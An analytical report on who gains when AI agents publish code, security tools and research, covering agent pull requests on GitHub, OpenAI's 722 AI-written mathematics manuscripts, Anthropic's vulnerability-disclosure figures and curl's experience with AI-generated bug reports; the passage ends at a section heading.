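Suppose an AI agent publishes a tool that tests whether a server has a certain flaw. A defender can use it to find machines to patch, and an attacker can use it to find victims. A thousand people download the tool once each, and each person is either a defender or an attacker. An assessor manages to trace 300 of them, all defenders.

If 300 of 1,000 downloads are known to come from defenders, the other 700 could come from attackers, defenders or a mix of both. The defenders' share could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 100%, and the evidence can't narrow that range without further assumptions. The economist Charles Manski developed this way of reasoning for problems such as surveys that some people don't answer.

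Studying the 300 more closely wouldn't help. The assessor would find 300 defenders if there were 400 and three in four left traces, or if there were 900 and one in three did. As long as no attacker leaves a trace, she can't tell these cases apart, though the first has 600 attackers and the second has 100.

She can narrow the range only by assuming something about the 700. The strongest assumption is that the 300 are a random sample of all 1,000. In that case, attackers almost certainly made fewer than 1% of the downloads, because a random sample of 300 would probably have included some attackers if they had made more. The assumption fails if attackers hide better than defenders, which they have good reason to do.

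A more modest assumption is that each attacker had some chance of being traced, say 1%. With 298 attackers, the chance of tracing none of them would be 0.99²⁹⁸, or about 5%. If the assessor rules out anything less likely than that, there were at most 298 attackers, and defenders made at least 70% of the downloads. If each attacker instead had a 5% chance of being traced, the same reasoning gives at most 58 attackers and raises the defenders' share to at least 94%. So even weak detection would be very informative. But the calculation holds only if attackers are traced independently of one another. If they all hide behind the same service, the assessor will probably trace either many of them or none, so finding none is much weaker evidence that there were few attackers. Some attackers may also have no chance of being traced.

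She could instead use outside knowledge about attackers. If she believes that at most 100 people in the world could use this tool for an attack, she can conclude that defenders made at least 90% of the downloads. But that estimate is based on known criminals and the skills attackers had in the past, so it could be badly wrong if AI agents now let unskilled people do the same work.

A second source of traces can raise the lower bound. If update reports reveal 200 more defenders, the range becomes 50–100%. That lower bound is too high if some of the 200 were already counted among the 300 under another name, or if an attacker was working from a company's hijacked computer. To lower the upper bound, the assessor needs evidence of attackers. If honeypots show that 20 of the downloaders used the tool in attacks, defenders made at most 98% of the downloads. But the 20 might be one person with 20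 addresses, or security researchers running tests.

Automated downloads complicate these estimates. If 400 of the untraced downloads were automated copying, only 600 people downloaded the tool, and the defenders' share of those is between 50% and 100%. Judging by the scikit-learn figures, telling automated downloads from human ones is guesswork. The share of downloads also doesn't measure how much power each side gains, because one attacker with the tool may be able to break into hundreds of servers, while a defender may look after only one.

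### Could publishers make users traceable?

A publisher could require people to register before they download anything. OpenSSL must already know which customers receive its fixes for versions 1.1.1 and 1.0.2. But users can pass on an open-source release, so the list would soon be incomplete. If the publisher forbade sharing, the software would no longer be open source. Attackers could also register under false names. The requirement would mostly stop people who can't or won't identify themselves, such as dissidents, and automated systems that install security fixes without waiting for a person. Anyone who stole the register could also use it to find out who runs a vulnerable program.

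Licence terms could instead ask users to report what they do with the code, and honest companies might comply. If reports doubled the number of traced defenders from 300 to 600, the range in the example would shrink to 60–100%. But the upper bound would not change, because someone planning to extort money from a hospital would ignore the licence. Debian developers judge such terms by asking whether a castaway on a desert island with a solar-powered computer could obey them. A castaway can't send reports, so a licence that demands them fails the test. The same duty would burden a volunteer who shares a copy with a friend, and many people would avoid the software to be safe.

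Watermarking hides a pattern in code or text that identifies its source. It works without the user's cooperation, but only if someone can examine the copy, so a publisher learns nothing from a watermark in a program on a company's private server. An attacker can also ask an AI model to rewrite the code, which may destroy the pattern. He can use a security finding without copying anything, by reading the advisory, understanding the mistake and writing his own exploit.

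To identify individual users, a publisher would have to give each of them a slightly different copy and record who received which, so watermarking would need registration as well. Different copies would also interfere with reproducible builds, a safeguard that Wheeler wants more projects to adopt. Reproducible builds let anyone compile the published source code and check that the result is identical to the file that everyone downloads. If every user's file is different, that comparison fails, and malicious code slipped into one of them becomes harder to notice.

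## Who gains when agents publish code or research?

AI agents already write a large share of new public code, but publishing code or a proof rarely empowers anyone by itself. A maintainer has to accept a code change, a security team has to set up a scanner, or a mathematician has to follow the proof. These steps take staff, expertise or computing power. Free outputs might spread power widely, or they might mostly strengthen organisations that already have these resources.

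### How much public code do agents write?

Programmers share much of the world's open-source code on GitHub. To change someone else's project, they submit a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes AIDev, a research dataset of 932,791 pull requests by AI agents. Its compilers recognised the agents by their account names, by labels and by notes in the record of each change. Fewer than 4% of the pull requests (33,596) are in the part of the dataset that covers projects with at least 100 stars, which are bookmarks by GitHub users. Most of the agents' pull requests therefore seem to go to projects that few people follow.

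Later counts suggest that agents' share is growing. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a private tracker, found agents' marks on 32.5% of the pull requests it sampled up to 27 September 2026. Robbes and colleagues, as summarised in Vaughan's *Agentic Very Much* (2026), found that adoption of agents in new GitHub projects was more than twice as high as in their study six months earlier. The true figures are probably higher, since Robbes and colleagues see strong signs that their method misses much of what agents do.

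People still start much of this work. The 33,596 pull requests to more popular projects came from 1,797 developers, an average of about 19 each, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026). The data don't show whether an agent submitted a change on its own or a person told it to.

### How much do maintainers accept?

Maintainers of popular projects accept most pull requests from AI agents, but the share depends on which pull requests are counted. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counts 6,774 merged and 4,274 rejected in projects with at least 500 stars, an acceptance rate of 61%. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers only proposed fixes, leaves out OpenAI's agent Codex, and reports that maintainers rejected 46%. GitHub's agent Copilot has an acceptance rate of 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents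 in Open-Source Projects* (2026) but 68% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which includes only closed pull requests that someone other than the submitter had reviewed or commented on.

Agents are also hard to compare with one another. When a maintainer assigns Copilot a problem, it opens a pull request itself, so its failures stay on the record. A developer who runs an agent privately can discard bad attempts before anyone sees them. Comparing agents with people is more informative if the same people submit work done with and without an agent. In one such comparison, by Watanabe and colleagues, maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than those the same people wrote themselves for the same projects, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026).

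How often a project has merged agents' earlier pull requests predicts whether it will accept a new one better than anything about the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make programs faster, reports that maintainers accepted 33% of these fixes in projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests, and 84% in projects that had merged over 90%. Some maintainers may have learned to use agents well, and others may refuse agents' work on principle. Users of one project may therefore get a faster program while users of another miss out on an equally good fix.

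Agents' code may not last even after it is merged. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that developers later rewrite or delete more of agents' code than of people's.

### From writing code to having users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers to see how much of the extra code written with AI tools becomes finished software. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been equally active a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI at the time were using it privately. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone) wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. Their commits, the bundles of changes that developers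 save, rose by 180%, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions meant for users.

The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work. A simplified, one-stage version of their model, with equal weights for code and human effort, is:

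Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the amount of code, H is the human effort that goes into checking and releasing it, and Y is the finished software. All three start at 1. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, finished software rises by only 21%. With unlimited code, the first term falls to zero and finished software rises by 26%, which is the most that code alone can add.

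A release may also have no users. Demirer and colleagues looked at Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose on all of them except SourceForge, where it changed little. But the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. Automated downloads may distort these figures, but they would be more likely to hide a fall in human use than a rise. The share of new apps with almost no audience also rose. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which.

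The extra code may still have empowered some people. The study leaves out software that companies keep to themselves, and an app with a single user may be very useful to the person who made it. But publishing such an app gives other people little, partly because anyone who can rent an agent could have it write something similar. Agents probably help more people when they improve software that already has users. If a maintainer merges an agent's fix into a library used on a million devices, the owners of those devices can benefit without having to find the fix themselves.

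### Security tools that anyone can use

A free security scanner helps both a program's owner and an intruder. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The contest ended in August 2025, and the finalists published their systems as open source. The security company Trail of Bits built one of these, Buttercup, which can run on a laptop, but users have to pay for access to an AI model.

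*An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation* introduces the Foundry Security Spec, a design that the network equipment maker Cisco published instead of a program. The spec sets out eight core roles for AI agents, such as detecting possible flaws, checking whether they are real and reporting them. It also contains about 130 requirements and eleven principles, each based on a failure in Cisco's own work. Cisco didn't publish its source code because the code is tied to its infrastructure and would be little use elsewhere. Users have to supply an AI model, have a coding agent build the system, and adapt it to their own software.

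Cisco gives no figures for how many organisations have done this, and nobody has to register to use Foundry or the DARPA systems. Download counts would be even less informative for a design than for a program, because one copy of a design might lead to a system that checks thousands of programs, or to nothing.

Cisco wrote Foundry for people who have permission to test software, but an intruder can follow the same instructions. If the target is open source, the intruder's agents can search the same files as the maintainer's. Some parts of the design are more useful to defenders, though. Foundry requires the system to cover a set amount of the code before it stops, and to keep a record that auditors can follow. An owner who wants to remove every serious flaw needs that coverage, whereas an intruder may need only one flaw and has no auditors. An owner can also search code that outsiders can't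 see.

Anthropic has instead restricted its strongest tools. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how about 50 partners searched for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public. Anthropic also offers qualifying customers' security teams the software it built around the model, including a program that maps code and sorts the findings. These tools are a club good, and small organisations that don't qualify can't use them. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, doubt that such restrictions will help, since general-purpose models keep getting stronger.

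The benefit of good tools depends partly on who is available to use them. Anthropic's business customers used its Claude Security tool to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, a faster pace than Anthropic saw for the open-source flaws it had reported. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

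On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written largely by an unreleased AI model. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and chose the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Anyone may reuse the manuscripts under an open-source licence. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

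About 42% of the main results OpenAI published in October come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers have to rely on the written argument. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and admits that results without Lean proofs may be wrong. Two months earlier, it had published only ten results, all with complete Lean proofs, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

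OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error within a day of releasing 722. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Anyone who builds on an unchecked result runs the risk that an error in it will invalidate their own work, as happened with the two papers that used the faulty construction.

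A Lean proof removes most of that risk, but people still have to check that the formal version matches the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, and found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, though not the one in the paper.

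A correct proof can also establish less than its announcement claims. In late October OpenAI said it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that particle physicists use. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics department website, argues that the proof shows only a weak form of existence, which the official problem statement excludes.

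### Who can build on the proofs?

A mathematician who trusts a theorem proved in Lean can use it in her own work without understanding the proof. But to learn a new method she has to read the manuscript, and some manuscripts are very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* describes a senior mathematician who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, Infobae reports, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at had got better at citing other people's work.

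OpenAI is in the best position to extend the results, because it has the model, the prompts and a record of the problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants the company to publish those problems too, which would help other researchers see where the model is weak. Meta's results are easier to imitate. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), mathematicians solved five open problems with Meta's Muse Spark in an ordinary chat window.

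AI can also help outsiders understand a proof. The physicists whom OpenAI had asked to handle the Yang–Mills result published its Lean code but withheld the 1,147-page written explanation. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups were using AI agents within hours to write their own explanations from the code. A group that can pay for agents may therefore need less specialist training, although someone still has to judge whether the explanation is right.

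### Reviewers' time

Mathematicians who check these manuscripts have less time for other work. If each one took an expert a week, which is only a guess, all 722 would take one person about 14 years. The Lean proofs should save a lot of time because a computer checks the steps. Most sciences have nothing like Lean. For example, a computer can't tell from a biology paper whether somebody did the experiment.

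AI-written papers have also put pressure on reviewers outside mathematics. In October 2025 the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere, because AI had made them so easy to produce. The rule saves moderators time, but journals and conferences now have to do the checking, and newcomers without a published paper lose a quick way to reach readers.

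OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand its results, ETV Bharat reports. As the manuscripts' publisher, it would then fund some of the work of understanding them, rather than leaving it all to readers. The events would probably be most useful to people who already know enough mathematics to take part.

### Spillovers and absorptive capacity

Economists call benefits that reach people other than the innovator "spillovers". In 2004 William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Those innovators could charge for their products, so someone who gives an output away presumably keeps even less of its direct value.

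But publishers can gain in other ways. Foundry may bring customers to Cisco, and impressive proofs may help OpenAI attract investors before its planned stock market launch. Companies that rent out agents earn money even if nobody uses the code those agents write. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 94% of agents' visible output on GitHub to three products: Claude Code, Cursor and Replit Agent. AI companies also benefit from work that other people publish. Scientific American reports a complaint that OpenAI's publicity for one of its August results ignored two recent papers by human mathematicians, whose ideas the result drew on.

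Nordhaus's estimate doesn't show which firms or consumers benefit most. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's 1990 answer for firms was absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. This ability depends largely on what a firm already knows, so firms that do their own research also learn more from other people's. A company that has never employed a security engineer may not realise that Foundry would be useful to it.

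### Do open outputs spread power?

Suppose a company with two security engineers and a company with a hundred both start using a free scanner. Each engineer can check and fix one flaw a week, and neither company had any way to find flaws before. The small company now fixes two flaws a week and the large one fixes a hundred, so the large company gains fifty times as much and the gap between them widens. But if the large company already had an equally good scanner, it gains nothing while the small company still gains two fixes a week, so the gap narrows.

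An open output is most likely to spread power when it gives others something that large organisations already had. Foundry partly fits, because Cisco had such a system and believes that other security teams are trying to invent one. It should most help teams that have the staff to build the system but not the experience to design it. The 722 manuscripts were new to everyone outside OpenAI, so they are more likely to favour departments with many specialists and money for AI agents.

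The evidence on code is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased commits most among less active developers, which suggests that the ability to write software is spreading. But those developers gained from using the tools, not from reading code that other people's agents had published, and the growing share of apps without an audience suggests that many newcomers don't reach users. None of these studies compares what small and large organisations gain from the same open output, so the claim that it favours large organisations rests mostly on what people need in order to use it.

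What a household gains depends on whether the company that makes its router can find the output and use it.

As with companies, how much attackers gain from a free scanner depends on what they already have. An intelligence service with good scanners gains little, while a small criminal gang that had none may gain a great deal.

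## How many flaws do AI agents find, and how many get fixed?

In the year to 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models listed 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source software, and maintainers patched 629 of them, as far as the company knows. Some critics take the gap as a sign that Anthropic oversold its models, while Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check findings and write patches. By its own count, the company had reported fewer than one in seven of the suspected vulnerabilities to maintainers, so most of the gap consists of findings it had not reported.

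### From a suspicion to a release

Anthropic picks widely used open-source projects for its agents to search and had scanned more than 1,000 of them by May 2026. The agents read the code and record candidate findings, which are suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has checked yet. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct crash or hypothesis as a candidate, so the total can rise whenever agents search more code or search the same code again. Repeated searches often find more vulnerabilities. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new vulnerabilities about 5% of the time, but repeated attempts found new ones in more than a third of the projects, according to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better*.

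Somebody then has to reproduce the flaw by making the program go wrong in the way the agent predicted. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do most of this, and they rate the severity of each real flaw from low to critical. Somebody also has to remove duplicates and check whether the project has already fixed the problem before anyone writes to the maintainers.

The maintainer reads the report and decides whether she agrees with it. If she does, she writes a patch, or corrects the one that came with the report, and tests it. Most users don't get the fix until the project releases a new version. All these steps took from March to 9 June for the OpenSSL flaw.

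### The figures for May and November

Anthropic (2026) publishes its totals on a web page, with a ledger that lists each finding it has reported or plans to report. As of 21 November, the latest figures were from 2 November. They cover open-source projects and exclude what the partners in Project Glasswing find in their own software. Anthropic did much of the open-source scanning itself, as SecurityWeek noted of an earlier set of figures.

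| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Judged valid after review | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list message by Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026), preserves most of the May figures. The number judged valid comes from ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*.

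By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates (17% of the total) and judged 94% of them valid. Maintainers received 5,087 reports, but only 1,862 of those had gone through this review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything it had, and it warns that some of these may describe flaws that don't exist. Maintainers replied to 3,635 reports (71%) and patched 629 flaws, which is 12% of those reported and 1.7% of all candidates.

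Another 4,147 findings had passed review but weren't counted as reported. Some are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are confirmed flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12% between May and November, but the number without a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic's totals grew by an average of 91 candidate flaws, 21 reports and 3 patches a day.

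Maintainers seem to fix the worst flaws first. In its May update, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of them (14%). They had patched 22 of the other 1,066 reported flaws (2%). The low overall rate therefore partly reflects a sensible choice to leave less severe flaws for later.

### Why "valid" doesn't mean "worth fixing"

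An outside firm judges a finding valid when it decides that the flaw is real. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. For example, a program might crash when its own administrator gives it a nonsensical setting. The crash is real, but a maintainer may reasonably do nothing because the administrator could have switched the program off anyway.

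The maintainers of curl have published unusually detailed verdicts on such findings. curl is a program and library for transferring data, and it runs in phones, cars and televisions. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received the results of a search of curl's code with Claude Mythos Preview. The results listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's security team confirmed one, of low severity. Three of the other four were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug.

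Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, though he thinks AI tools in general are much better at finding flaws than older kinds of tools. Results from one program are weak evidence about a model, and curl was a hard test because its maintainers had already searched it with several other AI tools.

A larger batch arrived on 5 November from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic started in October. It sends findings, without human review, to maintainers who sign up. The batch contained 45 supposed vulnerabilities, and the scanner rated 44 of them low severity. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs. The last report was completely wrong, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

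So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, described a real flaw in the code, which is close to the 94% on Anthropic's page. Only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standards. Those standards have risen, since Stenberg's team now dismisses more of the unlikely cases than it used to. But wolfSSL, an encryption library, had similar results. Of the 74 reports it received from the scanner, two were false and five became CVE records, according to a Russian news article, *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026).

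Anthropic's own check of the scanner gave a much better result. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional testers reviewed 97 findings from 48 projects and judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. All 97 were rated high or critical, though, while almost everything in curl's batch was rated low. The testers also wouldn't have to fix the flaws themselves.

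Those ratings are often too high. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The disagreement across all findings may be even larger, because maintainers usually give their rating in a published advisory and are less likely to write one for a flaw they consider trivial. By May, Anthropic's reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62%.

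A single finding can also matter more than a count suggests. In the autumn, an Anthropic researcher used OSS Scanner to find a flaw that Stenberg calls one of the worst in curl for a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could have taken control of a program that was uploading data to it. curl's maintainers brought their October release forward by a few weeks because of one serious report, evidently this one, and fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities in the same version (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). With more than 20 billion copies of curl in use, that one fix probably did more for users than all 45 reports in the November batch.

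### Why the totals don't add up

Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's numbers. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that there was "something fishy about the data". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he also objected that the company withheld the details and expected people to trust it, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One of his readers pointed out that he couldn't know this without the data he was asking for.

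The ledger lets outsiders check some of what Schneier wanted, but not all of it. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's description. When the company later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether it matches. A match shows that the description hasn't changed since Anthropic published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

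Garrity found that the ledger and the totals on Anthropic's page disagree. In early September, the page listed 421 findings as patched, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. By November, the page listed 629 and the ledger 217. News coverage, including Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), has used the ledger's lower count.

A delay in publishing could explain only about half of the difference. The ledger hides a finding's details until its disclosure window closes, and Anthropic's policy has been to wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing them in full. For the 421 findings patched by early September, that wait should have ended by late October. If Anthropic applied this policy to the ledger, the ledger would have shown roughly 421 fixes in November, minus any that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

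In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the results damning because Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates in two months but only 15 fixes. The 15 comes from the incomplete ledger, and by Anthropic's totals, maintainers patched 208 flaws in that time, which is still very few by comparison.

About 1,650 ledger entries are marked as duplicates, which Anthropic's glossary defines as cases where two of its own findings turned out to be the same bug. VulnCheck also treats these entries as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's findings wait. But findings that repeat something already known are marked "withdrawn", and that label covers only 419 entries, including some withdrawn for other reasons. Garrity's September article has better evidence of the harm that waiting does, namely 18 flaws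 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Anthropic's page may understate how many CVE records have come from the company's work. VulnCheck has traced 442 to Anthropic, while the page's count is 230. Some of the additional records probably come from outside the open-source search. In an April count by Garrity, 28 of the 40 CVE records that credited Anthropic's researchers and their partners were for Mozilla's Firefox browser.

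### How Anthropic explains the shortage of patches

Anthropic gave three reasons in May. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days its policy allowed, some had probably released patches without an advisory, and the whole system for handling reports was already overloaded.

The first reason has weakened with time. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those 1,596 reports, although some of the rest may be duplicates. Anthropic still has serious findings that are past the deadline and unpublished, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The second reason may still hold, but nobody knows how many silent patches there are. The third has support, since some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

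Anthropic also said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. At the time, 455 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had no patch. The average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, which would tend to be the ones that were quickest to fix.

The longest queue is at Anthropic itself. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months. By November, nearly 33,000 candidates remained unreported, and clearing them at the average pace since May would take more than four years. Many will prove to be duplicates or too trivial to report, but somebody has to check them. While a real flaw waits in that queue, its discovery doesn't help any defender, and an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it before the maintainer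 is warned.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner bypasses the company's own queue, speeding up reporting by leaving maintainers to check the findings. Anthropic intends it for projects that can already keep up with their serious reports. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling", but said Anthropic's unchecked reports were as good as those people send, and sometimes better. Maintainers differ in how many unchecked reports they can use.

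Anthropic also says it will gradually shift more of its support from finding flaws to fixing them (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and announced a fund with $35 million in credits for using Claude, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A project could use the credits to have an agent draft patches, but not to pay a maintainer to review them. In curl's November batch, some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix.

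### How other programmes compare

Other organisations also publish results, but they count flaws at different stages, so nobody can rank the programmes by their totals. In February 2026 Anthropic said that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that took part in Project Glasswing, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos Preview, 400 of them high or critical. Both figures count discoveries. The project's roughly 50 partners together found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in about a month, but Anthropic's announcement didn't include how many they had fixed.

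Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This total leaves out any candidates that Mozilla's engineers rejected or haven't dealt with, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 12%. Neither can the twelve OpenSSL flaws that AISLE claimed in January, because OpenSSL had already confirmed all of them when they were announced.

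curl is one of the few places where several tools have searched the same code. Before the Mythos test, its maintainers had used AISLE's system, OpenAI's Codex Security and a tool called ZeroPath. Over eight to ten months, these led to between 200 and 300 fixes, of which Stenberg thinks a dozen or more were for vulnerabilities. Mythos then found one vulnerability and about twenty other bugs. The earlier tools had an advantage, as Stenberg says, because there were more easy bugs left for them to find. The order in which a project tries its tools can therefore make a later one look worse than it is. It also means that each new search of well-examined code is likely to add less to what defenders can do.

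Google's agent Big Sleep found its first previously unknown flaw in real software in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws in August 2025, too early for a fair comparison with 2026 models.

For the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, also in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in open-source programs, so they could check the systems' findings against a known set of flaws, which real projects can't do. By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or 80%. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. Patches could score points without a maintainer having to find time for them, which probably explains much of the difference between 80% and Anthropic's 12%, though the planted flaws may also have been easier to fix.

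### Why owners fix their own code faster

Claude Security's users patched about 100 flaws a day in their own code, compared with about three a day for the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports. The comparison is rough because it depends on how many companies took part and how serious their flaws were, but code owners do have advantages in patching their own code.

An engineer who checks a finding in her own company's program can ask a colleague how people use that part of it, and she doesn't need to write a report that would convince a stranger. If the program runs only on the company's servers, she can test the patch and install it for every user at once, without having to agree on a publication date.

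A volunteer who maintains a library often can't tell who uses it, so he has to consider whether the patch will break a program he has never heard of. For example, curl runs on more than 110 operating systems. The volunteer also has to fit the work around a job, whereas the engineer's manager can postpone a new feature to make time for security. And a company can stop searching its own code when it has more findings than it can handle, but the volunteer can't stop strangers from searching his.

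Firefox shows that open-source projects can fix flaws quickly too. Mozilla employs people to work on the browser, and they could fix hundreds of flaws for a single release. If an AI model finds equally serious flaws in Firefox and in a library maintained by two volunteers, it is therefore likely to protect Firefox's users sooner.

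## What does a flood of AI reports do to maintainers?

Anyone can now ask an AI model to search an open-source project for flaws and send the project whatever it reports. A maintainer has to read each report to find out whether it is true. False reports waste her time, and true ones often take longer to deal with. curl's experience is unusually well documented because Stenberg writes about it almost every week.

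### Invented reports

In April 2019 curl set up a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting real vulnerabilities. It ran on HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many organisations. For years the bounty attracted skilled people, and curl paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg.

Then curl began to receive AI slop, low-quality AI-generated reports that look plausible but contain nothing true or useful. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes an example from May 2025, when somebody claimed to have found a "novel exploit" in the way curl handles HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report included a demonstration and a record of curl crashing, but the function the report blamed didn't exist and the record was fake. Stenberg admits that he spent far too long on it because he had little experience with such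 reports.

He estimates that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, and that by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. He thinks most senders wanted the bounty, which was $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Senders described the flaw as critical in nearly every report.

Stenberg tried three remedies before he gave up on the bounty. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He also shamed them in public, which deterred some but not enough.

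A rule against AI-assisted reports would also have kept out some of curl's best ones. In one week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*, curl received two slop reports whose demonstration code didn't use curl, along with several very accurate reports. Most of the accurate ones came from Joshua Rogers, who was also using an AI tool.

### From slop to accurate reports

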